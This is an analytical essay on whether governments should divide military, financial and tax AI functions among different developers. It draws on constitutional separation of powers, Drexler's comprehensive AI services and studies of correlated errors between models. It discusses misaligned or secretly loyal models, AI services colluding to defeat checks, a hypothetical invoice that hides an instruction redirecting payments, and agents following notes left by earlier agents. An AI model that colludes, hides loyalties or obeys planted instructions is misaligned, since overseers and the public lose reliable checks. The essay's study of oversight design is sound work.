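Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside, based on examples the company had withheld from the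 public.

The review was a fairly light one, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm, there is less reason to trust each more capable version. A developer that upgrades several functions on the same day exposes them all to the new model's unknown faults. Staggering the upgrades would help with some of these faults, and using separate developers would at least make it less likely that every function changed models together.

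Even a sound "low" rating would not settle whether a model is safe to run a treasury. Anthropic's argument mainly covers the use of its models inside the company, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use comparatively unlikely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It makes sense to start with these agents because they may help build the models that customers later receive. But an agent that writes code for its developer has different opportunities to cause harm from one that approves payments or selects targets.

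Anthropic also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe pervasive misalignment, but acknowledges that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. If a model has a context-dependent fault, years of good conduct in a tax office are weak evidence about how it will behave in a war. The same fault might also leave the tax office unharmed, so using one model in every function would not always mean losing them all together, contrary to the assumption in the numerical example.

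## What does the constitutional separation of powers teach?

Constitutional writers faced an older version of the same problem. A government needs enough power to rule, but whoever holds that power may use it to take more. They responded with the separation of powers, dividing authority among officials who can obstruct one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues drew on this idea when they described AI as a fourth centre of power. But it is a weaker argument for separating AI developers than the resemblance suggests, mainly because an army, a treasury and a tax office usually answer to the same person.

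### Power against power

In *Spirit of Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it until he meets a limit, so a constitution should set one power against another. He distinguished the three powers of making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. A ruler who held the first two could pass tyrannical laws and then enforce them tyrannically.

Some of the checks he had in mind could only block action. He distinguished the power of resolving, which is to give orders, from the power of rejecting, which is to annul someone else's, and thought a king should have only the power of rejecting in lawmaking. An AI model that can block a payment but cannot start one has a power of rejecting. It could not send pensioners' money to an accomplice, though it could still leave them unpaid by blocking their payments.

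Forty years later, critics of the proposed American constitution objected that it mixed the three powers. James Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), replied that they had misread Montesquieu, who admired a British constitution under which the king could veto laws and appoint judges. On Madison's reading, branches may share in each other's work, and a free constitution fails only when the same people hold the whole power of two branches. None of the American states he examined kept the branches completely apart, not even Maryland, whose constitution declared that they should be "forever separate and distinct".

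By this standard, a developer that ran all the AI in both the army and the treasury would be a danger, but one that supplied a third of each would not. Madison's doctrine therefore fits diversification better than it fits a strict rule of one function per developer, though it does not specify how large a share is safe.

In *The Federalist 48*, Madison argued that the branches must overlap, because a branch cannot stop another without some say in its business. He dismissed written boundaries on their own as "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution declared the branches separate but left judges and executive officials dependent on the legislature for their living. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature had taken over decisions that belonged to the courts. A procurement rule that gave the army one developer and the treasury another would also be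 a parchment barrier if nobody outside those departments could inspect their systems or stop a breach.

Madison argued in *Federalist, no. 51* that each department should have a will of its own, with as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and little control over their pay. He also wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," because the people in charge of each department need a personal motive to resist the others as well as the legal means.

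Separate AI suppliers meet few of these conditions. If an army uses Company A's models and a treasury uses Company B's, the same government chooses and pays both companies and can replace either. Their rivalry may lead them to check each other, but it gives neither a reason to resist the government.

The models themselves fit Madison's scheme even less well. He relied on officials whose ambition would lead them to defend their department's rights. Developers try to prevent AI models from being determined to protect their own position, which would be close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. If AI takes over an office's work, the will to resist encroachment by other departments still has to come from people.

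### The sword and the purse

Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse. The courts have neither, and depend on the executive even to carry out their judgments. By the purse, Hamilton meant the legislature's right to raise money and decide how the government may spend it. A treasury department pays out what the legislature has granted and, like the army, belongs to the executive. Hamilton's division is therefore not clearly a precedent for keeping military and financial AI apart.

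The American president directs the armed forces, the Treasury, and the tax and benefits agencies. Using a different AI developer for each would create divisions within the executive branch without changing the separation between branches. In *The Spirit of Laws*, Montesquieu wanted the army to depend directly on the executive because an army's business is action more than deliberation.

To protect the legislature's control over spending, a payments system would have to refuse any payment the legislature had not approved, whoever ordered it. Whether it did so would depend much more on who could change its instructions than on whether the army's AI system came from the same developer.

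Hamilton also saw that the branches could remain separate in name only. If judges depended on another branch, that branch could control them without abolishing any courts. He therefore wanted judges to keep their posts for as long as they behaved well.

The East India Company may be a closer precedent than any branch of government for a private company that supplies several functions. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, compares it to today's AI firms. In the eighteenth century the company collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. But it gave the orders itself, whereas an AI developer sells to a government that still gives the orders. The comparison therefore fits a developer that has hidden a loyalty in its models better than an ordinary contractor. Stanger's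 remedy is a federation of small AI systems under local control. No single company would be in charge of the whole, and users could take their accumulated data elsewhere. Her examples are libraries, union branches and congregations, which have little in common with an army.

### Checks within the executive

Separation inside the executive is a better model for the three functions. Katyal (2006) proposed it in *Internal Separation of Powers* after concluding that Congress had largely stopped checking the president in the war on terror. A president can read a vague law broadly, rely on the courts to defer to that reading, and veto any bill that would narrow the law. Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

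Katyal proposed instead that parts of the executive check each other. He wanted agencies with overlapping responsibilities, a legal duty to consult them, stronger protection for career officials, reports to Congress, and an impartial official to settle legal disputes between agencies. His working example was the State Department's Dissent Channel, which any embassy officer can use to disagree with the ambassador. In most cases the department must acknowledge the message within two days and answer it within two months, and it has procedures to prevent reprisals.

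Overlap between agencies had not been enough by itself. Katyal cites reporting that White House officials hid the final plan for military trials of terrorism suspects from both the national security adviser and the secretary of state. When officials did consult other agencies, political pressure distorted the advice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which was supposed to settle legal disputes, also advised the president. Katyal concedes that a strong president can thwart two agencies almost as easily as one.

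The same things could go wrong when one developer's model is supposed to check another's. An official could skip the second model or instruct it to be lenient, or the person who settles disagreements might want the order to go through. To make overrides visible, Katyal proposed that the president could overrule his impartial official but would have to report it to Congress. A government could likewise allow officials to override a second model's objection only if the system sent a record of the override to the legislature.

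Michaels argues in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* that agencies upset the founders' three-branch design when they took over much of the work of governing in the twentieth century, and that rival institutions within the administration later restored some of that design's checks.

A central bank usually has more protection than an ordinary agency. The president appoints the governors of the US Federal Reserve, but they serve fourteen-year terms and the bank covers its costs from its own income, so it comes fairly close to Madison's conditions. Such a bank could benefit from having its own AI supplier because its leaders can already refuse the president. An ordinary bureau of the Treasury would have to follow the president's orders whichever company's model it used.

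Limits on the domestic use of troops are the nearest legal precedent for separating AI systems by function. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. This keeps soldiers out of most administrative work. An equivalent for AI would bar the military's systems, whoever built them, from acting on tax or benefit cases. But the Act has exceptions, and the president decides when to invoke the best known, the Insurrection Act.

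### One party in two branches

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006) that even a division between branches can fail if the same group controls both. Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress and presidents to defend the presidency. Instead, they argue, politicians soon organised themselves into parties, and loyalty to a party often outweighs loyalty to a branch. The branches compete when different parties hold Congress and the presidency, but much of that competition disappears when one cohesive party holds both, even though the Constitution is the same.

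Montesquieu had noticed a similar weakness in Venice. One body made the laws, another carried them out and a third judged cases, but all their members came from the same nobility, which made them "almost one and the same power".

Suppose a ministry uses a developer's model to write regulations, and the legislature's staff use the same model to examine them. If the model has a secret loyalty, it resembles a party with members in both branches. Its copies may act together more reliably than party members do, because they have no separate careers or voters to divide them. Party members sometimes oppose their own side. As Katyal recounts, three powerful Republican senators tried to regulate detentions at Guantánamo Bay under a Republican president, who threatened a veto. Montesquieu also allowed that the nobles did not always want the same thing.

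The comparison with a political party is weaker if the model has no loyalty of its own. A party's members bring its aims into both branches, whereas an honest model serves the aims of whoever is using it. The same model could help the ministry defend a regulation and help the legislature attack it. The two branches would still share the model's blind spots, which is a good reason for the legislature to use a different developer's model, but this is more a problem of accuracy than of collusion.

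The remedies also differ, because voters can divide a government between parties only at elections, while a legislature can change its AI supplier as soon as its contract allows. Katyal suggests letting the minority party hold oversight hearings when one party controls everything. A legislature could adapt this by letting the opposition choose the AI model that examines the government's work.

### One president above every system

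Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could give a president far more control over the government than any president has had. The unitary executive is the legal theory that the president must control everything the executive branch does, because the Constitution gives the executive power to one person. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, thinks the real limit on presidents' control has been practical, since one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, some of whom delay orders, misread them or never learn what the president wants.

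He describes how AI could remove this limit. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would check their memos and recommendations with it. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct its wrong guesses. A president who now has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues could then impose a view on every wetland permit and organic food label.

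AI would also let a president do more with that control. Rozenshtein expects it to bring longer emergencies, personalised propaganda, and secret military operations that finish before Congress hears of them. AI could make enforcement nearly complete. Congress set some penalties high because it assumed officials would overlook minor offences, and a system that caught every offence would apply those penalties to every offender.

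Rozenshtein says none of this needs AI beyond what exists now or will within a few years. His early example is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which he says used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Meta could not refuse, because anyone can download Llama's weights. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done that week, and Rozenshtein told his audience that it used AI to judge whether their work was essential. He was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Goldsmith, where he said he knew of this only from public reporting and was not sure how far DOGE had got.

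In that conversation Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that a model could learn preferences as unstable as Donald Trump's. He also asked what would happen to the deliberation through which a president learns facts he did not know, and whether the government was competent to build such a system within five years. Rozenshtein replied that the model only had to follow the president's wishes better than human subordinates do. He said it would matter most in obscure decisions that no political appointee has time to watch, and least in famous ones. He accepted that total control was unlikely soon, but thought an agency could already score every asylum application with a model tuned to the president's policy. He argued that making the presidency even 10% more powerful would be a large change. This modest version of his claim is much easier to defend than the idea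 that one model could run the whole government.

Goldsmith suggested that a president might prefer several such models at different levels, some of them trained on the judgement of trusted subordinates. Both men thought this would still strengthen presidential control. Using models from several developers would also strengthen it, since a president could give them all the same written preferences.

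The number of developers matters little here, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an unlawful order can be carried out only if every person and model in the chain cooperates, and each decides independently.

| Who must cooperate | Chance that each refuses | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 officials | 1% | 0.004% |
| One model | 1% | 99% |
| Three developers' models, one per function | 1% | 97% |
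| One model | 90% | 10% |
| Three developers' models, one per function | 90% | 0.1% |

If each of 1,000 officials independently had a 99% chance of obeying an order, the chance that all of them would obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. This greatly overstates the protection, because real officials influence each other and one refusal rarely stops an order. But replacing 1,000 people with three models removes nearly all of the protection unless the models are much more likely to refuse than the people were. If they are, using three developers multiplies the effect. Even then, a president could reword the order or switch to a model whose weights are public.

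### Restraining the principal

Law-following AI is the proposal to train models to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought supports it because an AI perfectly aligned with its user would still be catastrophic if that user were staging a coup. Forethought lists open questions, including which laws a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. A narrower version would forbid models only from helping to undermine the constitutional order.

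The hardest question is whose reading of the law the model should accept. Katyal describes a dispute from early 2002, when John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a memorandum arguing that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to particular detainees. The State Department's legal adviser disagreed strongly, but the president adopted Yoo's position. A model that treated the office's opinions as law would have accepted that position too, while one that reached its own view might have refused, but then the answer to a question of treaty law would have depended on how a private company trained its model. Requiring the model to follow court rulings comes closest to Hamilton's view that interpreting the law is the courts' job, but courts are slow, and Rozenshtein points out that they usually defer to presidents in emergencies.

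Law-following AI would also obey orders that are lawful but oppressive. Rozenshtein thinks courts might well allow a president to punish every minor offence, since the president would only be enforcing laws Congress had passed.

Other proposals would help people outside the executive monitor it. Forethought proposes giving legislators and judges training, custom AI tools and technical advisers. It would also require agencies to log their use of AI, keep the logs as federal records, and automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. AI systems may be easier to audit than human officials because they leave written records that other AI systems can search. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with access to classified systems.

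He acknowledges that secrecy rules could exempt the most dangerous systems and that members of Congress who understood those systems might still defer to the president. In Madison's terms, these measures provide the means to resist but not the motive, which is likely to be weakest when the president's party controls Congress.

A president could also veto such reforms. Katyal is somewhat more hopeful, because interest groups find it harder to predict who will lose from a broad redesign of government than from a particular policy. In 2002 Congress did little about detentions, but it passed the Homeland Security Act, the most sweeping change to the executive branch in half a century. The same law weakened job protections for about 170,000 federal workers, so a redesign can also remove checks.

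If a congressional committee audits the executive's logs with a model from the executive's own supplier, a secret loyalty in that supplier's models could cause misconduct and also hide it from the committee. Congress could require its auditing model to come from a developer that does not supply the systems under audit. This rule would be much narrower than requiring separate AI systems for the army, the treasury and the tax office, and it would ensure that the branch that gives the orders and the branch that is supposed to check them use different suppliers.

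## Could AI be organised as separate services instead of one general system?

A government that uses a different AI developer for each function still puts a general-purpose model into each one. It could instead use many separate AI services, each built for one task, so that no single system could do everything. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for building AI this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

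Drexler argued against a common picture of advanced AI as one agent that pursues goals in the world and keeps improving itself. He did not address which companies should supply an army or a treasury. But if AI had developed as he described, much of the separation would have come from how engineers built it.

### How narrow services could add up

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of the idea's main critics, gives a stricter definition in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

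Narrow services can add up to general intelligence because building a new service is a task that other services can do. Suppose a port authority wants to predict storm damage to its cranes and no existing service can do it. One service would work out what the authority needs, others would design, train and test a new service, and the new service would join the pool. The pool could then do anything for which it could build a service, although no single service in it could do everything.

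Drexler also separates learning from performing. People learn as they work, but an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely make this split when they train a model and then release a fixed version. That version does not change in use, so testers can examine exactly what customers will get.

He saw little reason to build one all-purpose agent. People want particular things done, no single task needs every skill, and a pool of services that can build new ones could already do whatever the agent could. Combining all those abilities in one agent would make them harder to inspect without making them simpler. He still expected somebody to build such agents unless others prevented it, and he warned that advanced services could make them easier to build.

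### Limits on each service

The design relies on three limits: a bounded task, bounded time and known inputs.

Bounding a system's task should limit its abilities to those the task needs, because extra abilities use computing power and efficient training tends to remove them. Drexler expected that an efficient translation system would never be able to plan a vehicle's route. He did not want to limit what a system knows, since a good translator needs some history, chemistry and law.

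Giving each AI service a time limit should remove the motive for long-term schemes, because a service that finishes its job and keeps nothing has no use for extra money or for staying switched on.

Controlling a system's inputs is effective even when nobody understands how it works inside, because the system cannot use or pass on information it never had. Operators can also monitor which other services it calls. For example, a request for help making neurotoxins could set off an alarm if it came from a system that organises food production.

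A procurement payment shows how the limits work together. In this invented case, a ministry orders 500 tents at $400 each. The supplier delivers 300 but invoices the ministry for all 500, or $200,000.

| Service | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The invoice and the purchase order | Draft a payment |
| Checking | The draft, the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record | Approve or reject the draft |
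| Paying | Approved drafts and a register of suppliers' bank accounts | Send money to a registered account |

The invoice matches the purchase order, so the proposing service drafts a payment of $200,000. The checking service finds only 300 tents in the delivery record and rejects the draft, which would have overpaid the supplier by $80,000.

The supplier could also have hidden a line in the invoice telling any AI that read it to use a new bank account. The proposing service might follow that instruction, but the checking service never receives the invoice, and the paying service, which could be an ordinary program without AI, sends money only to accounts in the register.

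This is separation of duties within one function, and it fails if the services act together. According to Drexler, such collusion is easier when the colluders are few, have similar histories and objectives, can succeed without everyone joining, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. He recommends using many diverse systems with no memory of earlier cases, and having some of them criticise the others' work. He thinks people would do this anyway, because anyone who wants good answers compares proposals and asks for criticism. His case for this rests on reasoning, not trials with real systems.

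### Tasks that do not divide

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the idea with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not split into parts. To write his essay on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Paying for tents is easy to divide because offices were already splitting payments into steps long before AI. Planning a military campaign is probably hard to divide, as Ngo's essay was.

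He also pointed out that people mostly use the same mental faculties for different jobs. If many services needed similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient.

An overseer also has to choose the services and combine their work. Ngo feared that an overseer able to do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and plan far ahead, and that it could use the services for its own goals. This is a serious problem for separating government functions, because an overseer that assigned work to services in the army, the treasury and the tax office would control all three, however narrow each service was. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the task can be divided.

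Shah raised the more practical objection that, in computer vision and language processing, training one system to do a whole job had worked better than dividing the job into parts by hand. He agreed that services would probably come first, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Shah also doubted that a fixed model stays as predictable as Drexler suggested, because a model with external memory can plan and in effect learn while it works. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub, which supports Shah's view. Limiting how long a service runs therefore also means controlling where it can leave notes and what it can read.

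A service can stay within every limit and still produce something dangerous. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked why a bounded planning service would not propose a cure for cancer that involved killing everyone. Shah replied that a harmful step should be easier to find in a plan than in a system's own goals, though he could not really say why. Drexler would divide the research among different services, under human supervision, so that no system was given the whole problem. The tent payment is safer than either kind of planning because the checking service can only return yes or no.

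### Pressure to remove the human

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems which only inform people will lose out to systems that act.

One reason is speed. If a human check takes half the time of a financial trade, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay and may also add errors. Gwern writes that by about 2007, wins in chess contests between human-computer teams increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

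Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more capable. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to work on a hard case, learns more than one that cannot. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so with enough training it should perform at least as well as a system that cannot act. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of many systems failing together may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to build them to continue.

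These arguments are stronger against human approval than against separate services, because Drexler's services may include agents with bounded tasks. The two writers agree about trading. Drexler expected people to hand over control wherever speed decides the outcome, as in trading and missile guidance. He thought leaders would keep strategic decisions, since they have time to choose among options that AI systems prepare. Leaders can also approve a fast response in advance, as American nuclear planners do.

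Ngo was less confident. He argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, there is no reason to keep the chief executive. The law might keep a minister in office for longer, but a minister who approves every recommendation the AI makes has little control over it.

### After large language models

Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models. Developers train these large models once on broad data and adapt them cheaply to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Barnett thought Drexler's report gave the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task.

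Barnett explained the difference with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with a shared one.

At the same prices, one model shared by the three functions of government would cost $1.002 trillion, while three models trained by separate developers would cost $3 trillion. The savings that favour general models therefore also count against partition. However, a government would not have to pay the whole difference, because several developers have already built general models and sell them to many other customers.

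Barnett concluded that most important AI systems would descend from a few base models, so a fault in one of these could spread throughout the economy. He also thought that a few developers would be easier to control than many, which might roughly offset this risk. That offers little reassurance about secret loyalties, because the developer itself might have built them in.

An early sign of this change appeared in research that Drexler cited. Google had trained one translation model to handle 12 language pairs. It was no larger than a model for a single pair and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Larger multilingual models later did better than those earlier single-pair models.

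Drexler's report had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but in 2023 he acknowledged that language models had shown how one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought they had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that an all-purpose agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also said that such models could readily play the part of a dangerous agent. But he kept his main claim, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow role with further training or a prompt.

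Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) relies more on organisation than on specialised models. It treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct, and compares a well-run AI system to the institutions that build spacecraft. Several models compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Other systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, while monitors look for problems. Drexler argues that the results can be trustworthy even if some components are not, because critics and competitors would expose bad work.

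He thinks events have supported his view, since developers now commonly combine several components and organise agents around tasks. He still considers deceptive models and human misuse real risks, but sees them as engineering and governance problems that greater capability does not make inevitable.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists questions he has said little about. They include two that a government choosing AI suppliers faces: what happens when people do want agents, and what to make of models so large that only a few companies can compete.

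### One model in a hundred roles

By late 2026 the leading developers were selling general models as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies do this because their users want it and it makes business sense. The IRS's pilot agent for fraud cases, for instance, would carry out several steps that Drexler's design might have given to separate services.

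Gwern and Shah were therefore largely right about what developers would build. Drexler was right that people would use AI in many limited roles, but one model can fill them all, as GPT-4o did in ChatGPT Gov.

A hundred services may therefore all run on one model, each with its own prompt and role but with the same weights and developer. If the ministry that bought the tents used Model A for both proposing and checking, it would keep only some of the protection.

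| Protection | A separate model trained for each role | One general model in every role |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | Works if software controls what each service can read | The same |
| Bounded time | Works if nothing carries over between cases | The same |
| No unneeded abilities | Mostly works | Lost, since the model that checks invoices can also write malicious code |
| Independent judgement | Depends on how differently the developers trained the models | Weak, since every role has the same blind spots and any secret loyalty |

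Separate services can be much less effective at catching each other's errors if they run on the same model. Suppose a service running on Model A accepts 2% of forged delivery records, and a second service with unrelated weaknesses also accepts 2%. If both check every record, about one forgery in 2,500 gets past them. If both run on Model A, as many as one in 50 could.

Different prompts do little to fix this. Drexler says that shared histories make collusion easier, and copies of one model have the same training history. In 2023 he suggested making copies more diverse through further training as well as prompts. Further training, unlike a prompt, changes the weights, and it might remove a blind spot or a hidden loyalty. But a government could not count on that without knowing what to test for.

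The remaining protections, known inputs and bounded time, come mostly from ordinary software that controls what each service can read, write and remember. A government can have them with a single developer, and they would limit the damage from a faulty model in any function. They are also useful under partition, because partition does not limit what a developer's model can do inside its own function.

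Independent judgement requires a different model, at least for the checking. The second model helps to the extent that it catches forgeries Model A misses.

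## Would models from different developers fail or act together anyway?

If two models miss the same forged delivery record, a ministry that uses one to check the other is no better protected than if it had used only one. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program. Their theory also fits AI models, and researchers have since measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes. Separate systems can also act together without sharing a fault. In simulated markets, pricing programs that never communicate have learned to keep prices high.

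### Programs written apart

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method assumes that programs written independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then ran on a million randomly generated cases.

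Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as there would be if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Roughly half of the faults turned up in more than one program, and students from both universities had made the shared ones. For example, more than one student forgot that three radar points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0.

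Knight and Leveson tested only one task, with student programmers and programs of about 1,000 lines at most. They said the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding tools and 23 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed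 the smallest circle that contains them. Even among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different coding tools and both had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting was therefore much better at overruling one bad program than at correcting a mistake that many programs shared.

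### Hard cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input tends to make all of them fail.

Each input has a value θ, the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with probability θ², so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ². That average equals p² plus the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If the programs failed independently, the chance would be p² alone, which is true only if every input is equally hard.

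Suppose a batch of 1,000 forged certificates contains 900 crude forgeries, which every model catches, and 100 skilful ones, of which each model misses half at random. Each model then misses about 50 certificates, or 5% of the batch. Two models both miss about 25, or 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across the whole batch. This happens even though neither model copied the other and their errors on the skilful forgeries are unrelated.

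The same result is often written with a correlation. If two models each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5, this gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%, compared with 0.25% if the errors were independent.

Voting does worse than checking here. If three models vote on each skilful forgery, the majority is wrong half the time, so the vote misses 50 of the 1,000, the same number as one model alone. A majority vote does worse than a single model on any case that most models get wrong. For example, if each model missed 60% of the skilful forgeries, the vote would miss about 65%.

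These figures also hold only if the mixture of forgeries is fixed, but a swindler chooses what to send. A swindler who sent only skilful forgeries would get a quarter of them past both models. A low average rate of joint failure is therefore poor protection against someone who can look for the hard cases.

A government could try to choose models that tend to fail on different cases. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and shows that this reduces joint failure. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs could even fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This is hard to confirm. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that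 experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. A pensions office can count how many known forgeries two models both miss, but an army that wants fewer than one wrongful launch in a billion decisions cannot run enough tests to know whether it has achieved that.

### How often language models share errors

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong,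 so they don't show how often that happened.

Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across developers. Better models could still make joint failure rarer. If each model's failure rate fell from 5% to 1% while the correlation between their failures rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance that both failed would drop from 2.6% to 0.7%.

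A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. One possible explanation is that the two were built on the same base model. If so, a government that bought both to keep its systems independent would have two nearly identical models.

Kim and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. A payment-checking model from a second developer would have the same weakness.

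Shared errors matter even when no model is checking another's work. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms rank the same applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so errors don't explain the whole gap. But the result suggests a limit to partition. If a person's unusual records confuse the tax office's model, they may also confuse the benefits office's model, even though the two models come from different developers.

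In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of standard tests. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. The formula converts these correlations into rates of joint failure for two models that each miss 5% of forgeries.

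| The two models | Correlation of errors | Chance that both miss a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Truly independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| From different developers | 0.46 | 2.4% |
| Different models from one developer | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| Copies of one model that always agree | 1 | 5% |

On these figures, most of the benefit comes from using a different model, and choosing one from a different developer adds little. The gap was smaller still on Chen's harder set of questions, where the correlation was 0.40 for same-developer pairs and 0.38 for different-developer pairs. The correlations come from exam questions and could be quite different for forged certificates.

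Adding many more models does not solve the problem. Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Chen proves that with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee had doubted that a single correlation figure could capture this.

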